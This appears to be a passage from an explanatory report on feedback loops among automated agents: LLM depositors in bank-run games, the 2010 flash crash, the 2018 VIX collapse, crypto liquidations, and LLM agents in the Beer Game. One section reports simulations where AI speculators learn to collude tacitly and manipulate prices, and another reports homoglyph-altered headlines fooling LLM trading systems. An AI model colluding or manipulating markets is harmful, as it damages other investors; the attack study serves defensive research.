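| Total out of 35 | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |

Coalitions reduced the failure rate from 77% to 26%, and all nine remaining failures came from the two GPT models. With only five runs per cell, the figures for individual models are rough. A model that failed all five runs could still have a true survival rate of up to 43%. The difference of one run between coalitions and unpaid agreements means very little.

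Fu and colleagues had set the bank up close to the limit, but that alone does not explain why it failed. With more cash and higher returns on its assets, it still survived only 3 of 20 trials without promises. In a harsher version with coalitions, it survived 15 of 20. These tests used four of the seven models.

### Why early promises worked

A promise to stay removes one possible withdrawal, which makes it safer for others to stay and to promise the same, so promises are strategic complements too. In the ten-depositor bank, a depositor should leave if each of the other nine has more than about a 30% chance of leaving. If four of the nine have locked in their money, only five can still leave, and the threshold for each of them rises to about 64%.

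If promises lock in at least 6.5 of the 15 deposits in FRAIL from the start, the remaining depositors cannot withdraw enough to make the bank insolvent. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 deposits in the first round alone, just under that threshold. Much of their success may therefore come from leaving too few deposits free to cause a failure, whatever the other depositors believed.

Depositors also showed signs of greater confidence with coalitions. Those who had made no promise reported withdrawal probabilities of around 20%, while the figure rose towards 53% without any promises. One depositor running on Claude Sonnet 5 put its own probability at 5%, citing the certified total of promises and the absence of withdrawals.

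Timing matters because early withdrawals make the bank sell assets at a discount, and later promises cannot recover that loss. In versions that allowed promises, the bank survived 58% of runs in which depositors locked in the smallest share of deposits during the first three rounds and 91% of those in which they locked in the largest. This comparison does not establish that timing caused the difference, because models that promise readily may also be less inclined to withdraw.

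Paying depositors to stay worked less well than asking them. The bank counts each promised payment as a debt, and every 0.1 it promises reduces the withdrawals it can survive by almost half a deposit. Banks made such offers sparingly, so depositors locked in an average of 8.9 deposits, compared with 11.9 in coalitions.

Fu and colleagues also tested two other settings. In one, eight lenders decide at different times whether to renew their loans to a borrower. Without promises, 83% of these trials failed, nearly all of them before the borrower's first assets matured. In the other, investors fund a project that starts only if enough of them contribute, and they get their money back if it doesn't. Only 23% of these trials failed. The models tended to hold back there too, but waiting did not destroy anything the others needed.

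### Why the two experiments disagree

Anand and colleagues found that language models were fairly steady investors, while Fu and colleagues found that most of them brought down a viable bank. Part of the explanation is that the two games involve different levels of risk. In FRAIL, depositors get 1.114 for staying if the bank survives, compared with 1 for leaving. In the mutual fund game, staying pays 1.114 when nobody redeems and θ is 0.557, which is in the middle range and almost exactly where Anand and colleagues' models split. FRAIL has no condition comparable to the high θ at which those models were steady.

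The two games also differ in what happens when only some players leave. The mutual fund can always pay everyone who redeems, so if half the active investors leave, the rest earn less. In FRAIL, the whole bank fails if it loses slightly more than half its deposits.

Applying withdrawal probabilities over many rounds adds to the risk. If every depositor in FRAIL reported a 7% chance of withdrawing in every round, the bank would lose an average of 58% of its deposits over twelve rounds, enough to make it insolvent. A model that strongly favours staying might report 7%, but would answer "stay" if limited to one word. The simulation can therefore turn slight doubt into a run. This cannot be the whole explanation, because reported probabilities rose far above 7%.

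The prompts also differ. The FRAIL prompt describes the money as the depositor's savings and includes the reminder that "heavy redemptions in previous rounds may indicate elevated risk", which encourages depositors to withdraw because others have. The mutual-fund prompt gives only the payoffs and the value of θ. Anand and colleagues found fewer redemptions when they removed all mention of funds and money, perhaps because training makes language models cautious about financial risk. But giving the investors a more detailed story about the fund, with dollar amounts, made no significant difference, so a financial setting alone probably doesn't explain the high failure rate in FRAIL.

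The choice of models may matter more. Anand and colleagues' main results come from one DeepSeek model, and a later DeepSeek model was the only one in FRAIL to survive every run without promises. With a GPT model, they might have found much less steadiness. However, the later DeepSeek model failed all five times in the loan-renewal game without promises, so DeepSeek models are not steady in every setting.

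Neither experiment mixed different language models in one game. In each FRAIL run, every depositor used the same model, and so did the bank when it had decisions to make. If a model tends to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, all fifteen depositors share that tendency, which may be why so many entries in the table are 0 or 5. Real depositors would use different models, though the correlated errors described in the previous section suggest that this variety might help less than expected. A bank with a mix of depositors could survive if enough of them stayed, or fail if a few withdrew early and prompted the rest to follow.

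## How automated selling feeds on itself in markets

A falling market can spiral when many investors follow rules that require them to sell after a fall. Their sales lower the price further, which triggers more sales under the same rules. This resembles a bank run, except that depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to, while these investors may sell without any view of what others will do.

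### The selling loop

Suppose that investors who follow such rules sell $5 billion of shares for every 1% fall in prices, and that each $1 billion sold lowers prices by 0.1%. A 1% fall then leads to sales that lower prices by another 5 × 0.1% = 0.5%, so κ = 0.5. If bad news lowers prices by 2%, the resulting sales lower them by another 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total fall of 2% / (1 − 0.5) = 4%. These investors sell $20 billion of shares in total.

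The 0.1% figure depends on liquidity, which is how quickly investors can sell an asset without moving its price much. One measure of liquidity is market depth, the amount buyers are offering to buy near the current price. If depth halves, each $1 billion sold lowers prices by 0.2%, and κ rises to 1.

| Depth compared with normal | Price fall per $1 billion sold | κ | Final fall after a 2% shock | Sales by rule-followers |
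|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 0.50 | 4% | $20 billion |
| 80% | 0.13% | 0.63 | 5.3% | $27 billion |
| 60% | 0.17% | 0.83 | 12% | $60 billion |
| 55% | 0.18% | 0.91 | 22% | $110 billion |
| 50% | 0.20% | 1 | no limit | no limit |

Doubling the rule-followers' sales would have the same effect on κ as halving the depth. But rule-followers usually build up their holdings over months or years, while buyers can withdraw their offers in seconds. A loop that has been harmless for years can therefore become unstable within hours, even if no rule has changed.

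The example leaves out investors who buy because prices have fallen. If they buy $3 billion of shares per 1% fall, net sales are $2 billion, κ is 0.2, and the 2% shock leads to a total fall of 2.5%. Such buying is presumably why most falls stop. If these investors become too afraid to buy, κ returns to 0.5.

It also assumes that every billion has the same effect on the price. Many models, including Kohli's simulation, instead assume that the effect grows with the square root of the amount sold. If the first $5 billion still lowers prices by 0.5%, the final fall x in percent satisfies

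x = 2 + 0.5√x,

which gives 2.8% instead of 4%. If each sale has twice the effect, the equation becomes x = 2 + √x and the fall is 4%, where the simpler model gave no limit at all. Under this assumption, prices spiral out of control only if depth keeps shrinking as they fall.

### Rules that force sales

A leverage limit is one such rule. An investor with leverage of 5 holds shares worth five times its own money, such as $100 million of shares bought with $20 million of its own and $80 million of debt. If prices fall by 1%, the shares are worth $99 million and the investor's own money shrinks to $19 million. To return to leverage of 5, it must sell $4 million of shares, leaving $95 million. A 1% fall therefore forces the investor to sell about 4% of its holdings. Investors like this would need to hold only $125 billion of shares together to produce the $5 billion of sales in the example.

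A margin call is a lender's demand for more money when the borrower's own stake becomes too small. If the same investor's lender requires a stake of at least 15% of the shares' current value, it makes no margin call until the shares have fallen by 5.9%, to $94.1 million, of which $14.1 million belongs to the investor. The investor then has to add cash, or the lender sells the shares. Margin calls therefore cause no sales at first, then many at once.

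Much of the selling in Kohli's simulation comes from volatility targets, rules that react to the size of price movements in either direction, so a sharp rise can also lead to sales. Kohli cites estimates that up to $2 trillion is under some form of volatility management.

The loop also links investors who have no rule or lender in common but own the same shares. In August 2007, many quantitative equity funds, which use computer models to pick shares to buy and shares to bet against, held similar positions. When some of them cut their positions, prices moved against the others, which then had to cut theirs. Software picked the shares and placed many of the orders, though managers could still decide how much risk to shed. The market index did not fall on 7 and 8 August, when the heavy losses began, because the funds were selling some shares and buying back others.

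### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the day in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said that sellers were struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon.

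At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The group used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

The rule treats high volume as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when short-term traders sell the same contract to one another. Suppose that other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and that each contract from the program changes hands h more times after the first sale. Each contract the program sells then adds 1 + h to the volume, and the program responds to that volume by selling more in the next minute. The gain of this loop is

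κ = 0.09 × (1 + h).

With no resales, κ is 0.09 and the program settles at about 2,000 contracts a minute. With five resales, κ is 0.54 and the program settles at about 3,900. With slightly more than ten, κ reaches 1, and the program keeps speeding up until it runs out of contracts.

Real high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades many times a second and rarely holds anything for long, did trade contracts back and forth with each other. CFTC and SEC staff found that in one 14-second period just before the E-mini's price reached its lowest point, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

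The best data on these traders come from *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who had a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the buyer's and seller's accounts. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they looked for those that bought and sold all day while holding only small positions. They classed the 16 most active of these as High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as Market Makers.

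In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the Market Makers never held more than about 1,500, so these intermediaries could hold only a small part of the difference. Other buyers had to take the rest.

Most of it went to a third group, who probably bought E-minis because they had become cheap relative to the underlying shares and sold those shares at the same time. This kind of trading, called arbitrage, keeps the two prices close together. Here it also spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

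By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy E-mini contracts totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth that morning. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. At that rate, it alone could have used up the remaining offers in less than 25 seconds. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

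The program kept selling until it finished at about 2:51. It sold its last 40,000 contracts, more than half the order, in about six minutes while prices were rising. This is good evidence that the disappearance of buyers mattered at least as much as the amount on sale.

Trading in single shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that investors trade like shares) was disrupted more severely. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell them had set their software to pause if prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. This was a sensible precaution for any one firm, but when many firms paused together, some of the few offers left were placeholder quotes at prices such as one cent, which nobody had expected to trade at.

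Stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a price falls to a set level, then reached a market with almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. A few shares rose sharply, including those of the auction house Sotheby's, which changed hands in one trade at $100,000 a share. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its price before the drop.

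The population had changed less than in a lockdown or a bank panic. Investors were more nervous than usual, fewer wanted to buy, and one large investor wanted to sell. Software carried out most of the other actions, including volume-based selling, rapid resales, arbitrage, trading pauses and stop-loss orders.

### The dispute over its causes

The regulators' staff began their account with the sell program, while Chilton wrote that "there was no one culprit". The market-data firm Nanex argued that the program had only posted offers and waited for buyers. But Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, examined the program's orders and found that half were market orders, which accept the best available price. They also argue that arbitrage between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down during the crash. Another study found unusually one-sided trading in the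 hours before the crash.

The role of the fastest traders is also disputed. A 2011 draft of the same paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues' *The Flash Crash*, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The later version instead emphasises that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. Both can be true, because the same pattern of selling can move prices more when there are few buyers. On an ordinary day, a firm that reaches its limit sells a few thousand contracts and other traders buy them. On 6 May, high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, when hardly anyone was buying, and the price dropped sharply.

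Kirilenko and colleagues' data cannot show how much this contributed. Because prices and traders' holdings affect each other, they do not claim to have identified the causal effect of either on the other. Their records also contain only completed trades, so they do not show which firms cancelled their offers to buy. The paper is also not an independent check on the regulators' account, which drew on an early version of it.

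CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, found that automated trading had helped to stabilise its futures market during the crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub. CME earns money from that trading, so it had a financial interest in that finding. In testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, finance professor James Angel blamed part of the damage on bad price data. He argued that firms that would normally have bought as prices fell could not trade without reliable data.

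In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with using software to place large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, and said this had contributed to the crash. Such orders make it look as if many people want to sell. He pleaded guilty the following year, but the plea does not establish how much of the crash he caused.

Most of these explanations are compatible, because a sell order of a given size pushes prices down further when there are fewer buyers. Researchers disagree about which factor, if removed, would have prevented the crash, and they can't test this directly because the day can't be rerun.

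### The rebalancing formula and 5 February 2018

Some funds have to trade every day to keep a promise to their investors. A leveraged fund promises m times the daily return of some asset. If m is 2 and the asset rises by 1%, the fund should gain 2%. If m is −1, the fund is an inverse fund and should lose 1% on the same rise.

Suppose the fund starts the day with assets A, so its position in the asset is worth mA. The asset then returns r.

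- The fund's assets become A(1 + mr).
- Its position becomes mA(1 + r).
- To give investors m times the return again tomorrow, it needs a position of mA(1 + mr).

The trade it has to make is the needed position minus the actual one:

mA(1 + mr) − mA(1 + r) = m(m − 1)Ar.

For example, an inverse fund with m = −1 and A = $2 billion has sold $2 billion of the asset short, so it profits if the price falls and will have to buy the asset back later. If the price rises by 20%, the fund loses $0.4 billion and has $1.6 billion left, while its short position is now worth $2.4 billion. It has to buy back $0.8 billion to reduce the short position to $1.6 billion. The formula gives the same answer, (−1) × (−2) × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. The fund therefore buys after a rise, and its purchase can push the price up further.

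| Multiple m | Purchase after a 1% rise, per $100 of assets |
|---|---|
| −2 | $6.00 |
| −1 | $2.00 |
| −0.5 | $0.75 |
| 1 | $0 |
| 1.5 | $0.75 |
| 2 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $6.00 |

After a 1% fall, the same funds sell these amounts. Funds that bet on a rise and funds that bet on a fall take opposite positions, so one might expect their trades to cancel out. In fact they all trade in the direction in which the price has just moved, and their trades add up. (The investor with leverage of 5 follows the same formula. With m = 5 and $20 million of its own money, a 1% fall requires it to sell 5 × 4 × 20 × 0.01 = $4 million.)

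In early 2018 this arithmetic applied to a small market, the one for VIX futures. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next month. It is calculated from option prices and usually jumps when shares fall. Share prices had been unusually calm in 2017, so betting against VIX futures had been very profitable, and investors had put billions of dollars into products with m = −1.

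The size of these products determines the loop gain, κ. Suppose they hold $4 billion in total and that buying $1 billion of VIX futures raises the price by 10%. After a 1% rise, they have to buy 2 × 4 × 0.01 = $0.08 billion, which adds 0.8%, so κ = 0.8. If a fall in shares raises VIX futures by 20%, the loop amplifies the rise to 20 / (1 − 0.8) = 100%, and the products lose everything. With $2 billion in total, κ would be 0.4 and the rise would end at 33%. A product can therefore become dangerous just by growing, even if its rule stays the same and each investor's stake is small.

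On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by about 4%, and the VIX rose from about 17 to about 37. VIX futures roughly doubled on average, and much of the jump came around the stock market's close, when exchange-traded products tied to them had to rebalance. The largest inverse product, a note called XIV with nearly $2 billion in assets, lost more than 90% of its value in a day. Its issuer, Credit Suisse, closed it later that month.

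The population had changed well before that day, as investors moved their money into bets that markets would stay calm. The products rebalanced automatically each day, and anyone who knew a product's size and the day's return could calculate roughly how much it would have to buy. Other traders could buy first and sell to it at a higher price, and those who might have sold early had a reason to wait.

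The loop could also include the stock market. A dealer that sells VIX futures loses money if shares fall and the VIX rises, and can protect itself by selling share futures. These sales lower share prices, which raises the VIX again. It is hard to say how much of the day's fall in shares came from this, because investors were also selling for other reasons.

The fund company ProShares soon reduced the multiple, m, of its main inverse VIX fund from −1 to −0.5 and of its leveraged VIX fund from 2 to 1.5. This lowered m(m − 1) from 2 to 0.75 for both funds, so they now have to trade less than half as much for the same assets and price movement.

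### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

The rules on cryptocurrency exchanges leave traders even less time to find more money. Much of the trading there is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Regular payments between traders betting on a rise and those betting on a fall keep the contract's price close to the coin's. Trading never stops, and traders can borrow heavily.

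*Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives the example of a trader whose stake disappears if the price falls by about 10%. With tenfold leverage, a stake of $1,000 supports a position of $10,000, which loses $1,000 if the price falls by 10%. With 20-fold leverage, a 5% fall wipes out the stake, and with 50-fold leverage, a 2% fall does. To avoid being left with the loss, the exchange closes the position before the stake is gone. This is called a liquidation, and if the trader bet on a rise, it means selling the position.

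Liquidations happen at particular prices, so a tiny difference in the first shock can decide whether a cascade starts. Suppose an exchange will liquidate $2 billion of positions at each of three price levels, 5%, 6% and 7% below the starting price, and each $1 billion sold lowers the price by 0.5% of its starting value. An initial fall of 4.9% triggers no liquidations. An initial fall of 5% triggers the first, which lowers the price to the 6% level and triggers the second, which triggers the third in the same way, leaving the price 8% down. A single average value of κ could not predict both results.

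If the price drops faster than the exchange can sell, someone other than the trader has to bear part of the loss. Suppose a trader put up $1,000 for a $10,000 position, and the exchange closes it only after the price has fallen 12%. The loss is $1,200, so the exchange covers the missing $200 from an insurance fund. On $1 billion of such positions, the fund would have to cover $20 million.

Suppose the fund contains only $15 million. The exchange covers the remaining $5 million through auto-deleveraging, which forces traders on the winning side to give up part of their profit. It closes $250 million of the losing positions against traders who bet on a fall, at a price 10% down instead of the market's 12%. The winners forgo 2% of $250 million, or $5 million. They also lose their positions while the bets are paying off, even though they were solvent and had made no mistake.

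*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) explains that most exchanges choose which winning traders to deleverage by multiplying each trader's percentage profit by their leverage and starting with the highest score. A trader who is up 20% with leverage of 10 scores 2, while one who is up 50% with leverage of 2 scores 1, so the exchange picks the first even though the second has the higher return. The paper cites an estimate that 95% of perpetual futures trading takes place on exchanges that use this kind of queue.

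Crypto prices fell sharply on Friday 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, and kept falling into 11 October UTC. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports that describe the fall as one of the largest liquidation cascades in the history of crypto derivatives. Several major exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, used auto-deleveraging, which closed about $2.1 billion of positions on Hyperliquid in 12 minutes.

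Many traders had borrowed to bet on rising prices, so the bad news hit them all at once. Software then handled every step, including the final allocation of losses. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* explains why exchanges use rules to allocate these losses. A traditional futures market can pursue a member for unpaid losses over the following days, but a crypto exchange often cannot recover money from traders who hold their own funds, so it has to restore its solvency immediately.

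Auto-deleveraging can weaken the selling loop, because the exchange matches losers directly with winners instead of sending another sale to the market. It can also start a new loop. Suppose a trader owns $1 million of a coin and holds a bet of the same size against it, so price changes cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet, the trader has $1 million at risk in a falling market and may sell the coin.

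Pooled collateral spreads forced selling from one coin to another. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* distinguishes accounts that hold separate collateral for each position from accounts that share collateral across all of them. When collateral is shared, a loss on one coin can force the exchange to liquidate a trader's position in another, which lowers the second coin's price even without bad news about it.

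### Speculators who profit from the loop

In the events so far, most of the damage came from firms and investors who were trying to protect themselves. A speculator might instead start a feedback loop on purpose. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) models a market with a few well-informed speculators, trend-followers who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs who trade against mispricing but have too little money to remove it.

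Speculators need the trend-followers to make a profit. If speculators buy enough shares to raise the price from 100 to 110, they pay 105 on average. If nobody reacts, selling the same shares takes the price back to 100, so they receive 105 on average and gain nothing. But if trend-followers react to the rise with κ = 0.5, the initial rise of 10 becomes 20 and the price reaches 120. If the speculators can sell before the trend-followers respond, they sell between 120 and 110 and make about 10 per share. The trend-followers then react to the falling price and deepen the fall. Speculators can also do this in reverse, driving a price down and buying cheaply at the bottom.

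However, it is hard for the speculators to cooperate, because once the price has reached 120, each would do better by selling before the others. In theories of collusion, the others usually prevent this by punishing whoever sells early, but they have little means of doing so if no large bubble has formed.

Dou's simulations tested whether software could overcome these obstacles. The speculators were learning programs like the Q-learning investors in the previous section, but they could also plan ahead. By making their behaviour depend on past prices, they learned to coordinate both pushing prices and unwinding their positions without communicating. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that made the market considerably more fragile.

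Slides by Goldstein (2026), who developed the model with Dou and Ji, also summarise their earlier work on simpler learning programs. Acting as speculators, these programs learned to trade less aggressively against one another, which kept their profits high and made the market less liquid. When prices contained little random noise, the programs used prices to detect and punish rivals that traded too much. When there was a lot of noise, they abandoned aggressive strategies too early after unlucky results, and all ended up trading cautiously. Goldstein calls the second case "artificial stupidity". Low liquidity raises κ in the selling loop, so even this unintended collusion could make a later crash worse.

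Goldstein points out that collusion law is hard to apply here because authorities look for messages or shared intent, and these programs have neither. Software can learn such strategies in a simulated market with a few speculators and a steady supply of trend-followers. In a real market, trend-followers might lose their money or change their rules, and new speculators might join and compete the profits away. The simulations therefore give regulators a reason to look for this behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that it is already happening.

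### AI agents and crowded trades

Studies of AI in real portfolios have so far described crowded trades and successful manipulation, but no crash traced to AI agents. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* reports that Meng and Chen examined nearly one million records of institutional fund holdings and found that portfolios became more similar as AI use spread, especially among the firms that used it most. Quantitative funds were in a similar position before August 2007. But firms that adopt AI may also be alike in other ways, such as favouring the same large technology companies, so the pattern does not prove that AI caused the similarity.

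Meng and Chen also model how a profitable trading signal decays as more investors find it. In their model, the signal loses half of its excess return in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI became widespread. Faster decay could make crowding shorter-lived if investors leave a strategy as its profits shrink. It could also lead them to borrow more to keep their returns up, as leveraged funds often do, which would raise the loop gain.

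The second set of findings concerns false information. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov built ten share-trading systems on language models, then altered news headlines in ways that readers would hardly notice, such as by replacing letters with near-identical characters. All ten systems made money in a 14-month test with unaltered headlines, but the altered headlines fooled all of them. In the worst case, changing headlines about one share on one day lowered a system's total return by about 18 percentage points. These changes could escape a human check, unlike the misleading comments in Ross and colleagues' simulation, which stated openly what traders were meant to believe.

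Neither study measures how much the firms would have to sell in a crisis. Two funds can own identical shares and behave very differently after a 5% fall if one has borrowed four fifths of its money and the other has no debt. A regulator therefore cannot calculate κ from holdings alone. It would also need to know each fund's debts, volatility targets and loss limits, and how much market depth would remain when the fund had to sell. Kohli estimates that agents managing 10% of the market would have deepened the crash of 2020 by about 8.6 percentage points, but had to assume values for most of these quantities.

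## How errors grow on the way up supply chains and public services

A factory usually sees only its wholesalers' orders, and a wholesaler sees only the shops' orders, whereas everyone in a stock market sees the same price. Factories and wholesalers therefore have to guess customer demand from the orders they receive, and their guesses affect what they order in turn. This often produces the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely at each step from shop to factory. Hewlett-Packard noticed the effect with one of its printers. A major reseller's sales of the printer varied somewhat, its orders varied much more, and the printer division's orders for chips varied more still.

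### Why orders vary more than sales

Suppose a shop orders once a week. It forecasts weekly sales as the average of the last p weeks, and it wants enough packs, on the shelf or on the way, to cover L weeks of forecast sales. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare count L as the delivery time plus one period, because the stock also has to last until the shop can order again. The shop's weekly order is

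order = last week's sales + L × (new forecast − old forecast).

The first part replaces what the shop sold, and the second adjusts its stock to the new forecast. The forecast changes by 1/p of the difference between the newest week's sales and those of the week that drops out of the average, so

order = (1 + L/p) × newest week's sales − (L/p) × sales p weeks earlier.

If sales in different weeks are independent and equally variable, the variance of this sum is the variance of sales multiplied by the sum of the squared weights:

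variance of orders / variance of sales = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

This bound comes from *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000). It is a minimum because many shops also revise their safety stock, the reserve they keep for unusually busy weeks, which makes their orders vary more. With L = 2 and p = 5, the ratio is 2.12, so the typical swing in orders is about one and a half times the typical swing in sales. If p drops to 2, the ratio rises to 5 and orders typically swing more than twice as much as sales.

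### A short memory and a sharp jolt

Now suppose weekly sales jump from 1,000 packs to 1,100 and stay there. With L = 2 and a five-week average, the shop orders 140 more packs a week than before for five weeks, 100 to cover the extra sales and 40 to build up stock. With a two-week average, it orders 200 more a week for two weeks. The shop adds 200 packs to its stock in both cases, but the shorter average makes it do so in two weeks instead of five.

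If a wholesaler and a distributor apply the same rule to the orders they receive, each mistakes the stock-building of the firm below for demand. The table shows how much each firm's weekly orders change, ignoring the time orders take to travel up the chain.

| Forecast | Weeks after the jump | Customers | Shop | Wholesaler | Distributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-week average | 1–5 | +100 | +140 | +196 | +274 |
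| | 6–10 | +100 | +100 | +84 | +39 |
| | 11–15 | +100 | +100 | +100 | +106 |
| Two-week average | 1–2 | +100 | +200 | +400 | +800 |
| | 3–4 | +100 | +100 | 0 | −400 |
| | 5–6 | +100 | +100 | +100 | +200 |

With two-week averages, the factory's orders go from 1,000 to 1,800 and then to 600, although customers never buy more than 1,100. If sales later drop back to 1,000, the same swings occur in reverse. Shortening the training window, the usual fix for a forecast after a sudden change, can therefore help the shop but hurt its suppliers.

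The swings grow more slowly if every firm forecasts from what customers buy. Each firm then adds only its own 40 packs of stock-building to the order it receives, so with five-week averages the first increases are 140, 180 and 220 instead of 140, 196 and 274. With two-week averages, the distributor's increase falls from 800 to 400. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment with human participants in which Croson and Donohue found that sharing inventory information along the chain also eased the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it.

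### How shortages close the loop

So far the orders have only travelled one way, but a shortage can turn the chain into a loop. Suppose fifty shops need 7,500 packs a week between them, but their wholesaler has only 5,000 and fills two thirds of every order. The next week, each shop orders one and a half times what it needs, hoping to get the full amount. Total orders rise to 11,250, so the wholesaler can fill only 44% of each. The shops raise their orders again to make up for this, and the total reaches 16,875. Each increase is one and a half times the last, so κ is 1.5, even though customers want no more than before. Once the wholesaler has enough stock, the shops no longer need most of what they ordered and start cancelling.

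The shortage of computer chips for cars shows how orders can swing in both directions. Carmakers cut their chip orders in spring 2020, when car sales collapsed. Sales recovered within months, but by then chipmakers had sold much of the capacity to electronics companies, and carmakers had to halt some production in 2021. The shortage then gave buyers a reason to order more chips than they needed. A factory fire in Japan and a winter storm in Texas also reduced supply, so cancelled and inflated orders explain only part of the shortage.

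### Industries that smooth demand

Many industries do not amplify variation in demand. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variation in the flow of goods into each American industry with the variation in that industry's sales. Wholesale industries amplified the variation, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries.

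Seasons explain much of the difference. Cachon and colleagues found that industries with highly seasonal demand tended to smooth it. A toy maker, for example, knows that Christmas is coming and can build up stock all year, so its production varies less than its sales. Of 75 industries, only 39 amplified swings in demand overall, but 61 did with the seasonal pattern removed. The higher number is probably the better guide to a lockdown or a panic, since firms can't build up stock for an event they don't expect.

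Company-level data also show amplification, though it is usually modest. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* examined 4,689 public American companies from 1974 to 2008 and found that purchases varied more than sales at about two thirds of them. The average amplification was 15.8% of the variability in demand, and the median was 6.7%. The formula gives much larger figures for short averages, but quarterly data don't show swings that last only a few weeks, and real firms may use longer averages. Neither dataset extends to 2020.

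### AI agents in the Beer Game

Researchers often study ordering decisions with the Beer Game, a simulation that business schools have used since the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next stage up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Shipments typically take two weeks, and players pay for both unsold stock and unfilled orders. Many players forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received, so they order too much.

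In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared the models' costs with those of more than 100 students. Without special help, Qwen-3 4B's costs were 77% below the students' and GPT-5 mini's were 33% below. Older models' costs were roughly twice the students'. The table shows the newer models' results over 30 games of 25 weeks.

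| Model | Average total cost | Costliest game | Standard deviation, as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

GPT-5 mini's most expensive game cost more than twice as much as its average game. Customer demand, the instructions and the rules were the same each time, so the variation came from the models' own decisions. Long and colleagues found that in Qwen's games, the retailer's orders varied little from game to game, while the distributor's and factory's orders varied most.

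They call this "agent bullwhip", meaning that the variance of an order across identical games grows from one stage to the next or from one week to the next. It can grow over time because an unusual order changes how much stock the agent has later, which affects its next order. Each agent is therefore part of a loop with its own inventory. For orders in general,

total variance = variance caused by demand + variance caused by the agents' decisions.

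Sharing data on customer demand mainly reduces the first part. Long and colleagues tried to reduce the second by having the model answer 10 or 100 times for each order and using the most common answer, but the games varied just as much as before. They conclude that the models lack a stable way of managing stock and make systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders. This explanation seems incomplete, because an agent that always made the same error would play every game alike. Perhaps the most common answer often led by only a small margin, so chance still decided some early orders and the differences grew from there.

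Limiting how much each agent could spend prevented some panic orders and reduced costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week reduced costs by 18%, 25% and 7% for the same three models. But adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility made the more advanced models perform worse than with the current week's figure alone. Data on inventories, which had helped people in Croson and Donohue's experiment, often made the agents' swings larger. Further training that rewarded the models for lowering the whole chain's costs improved reliability most.

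*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found a clear bullwhip effect in teams of identical language models, though their orders varied less than those of human teams. These experiments show that language models can produce the effect without human panic. But they have only one firm at each stage, so they don't show what happens when fifty shops run by similar agents change their orders at once.

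### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Software in hospitals and public agencies often passes work to people, whose time is limited, just as a factory's capacity is. Many American hospitals, for example, use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 on the risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Many hospitals set it to alert staff at a score of 5 or 6.

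Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted how many alerts a threshold of 6 would produce, with at most one per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' records by the week covid-19 patients first arrived.

| Week | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first covid-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
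| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
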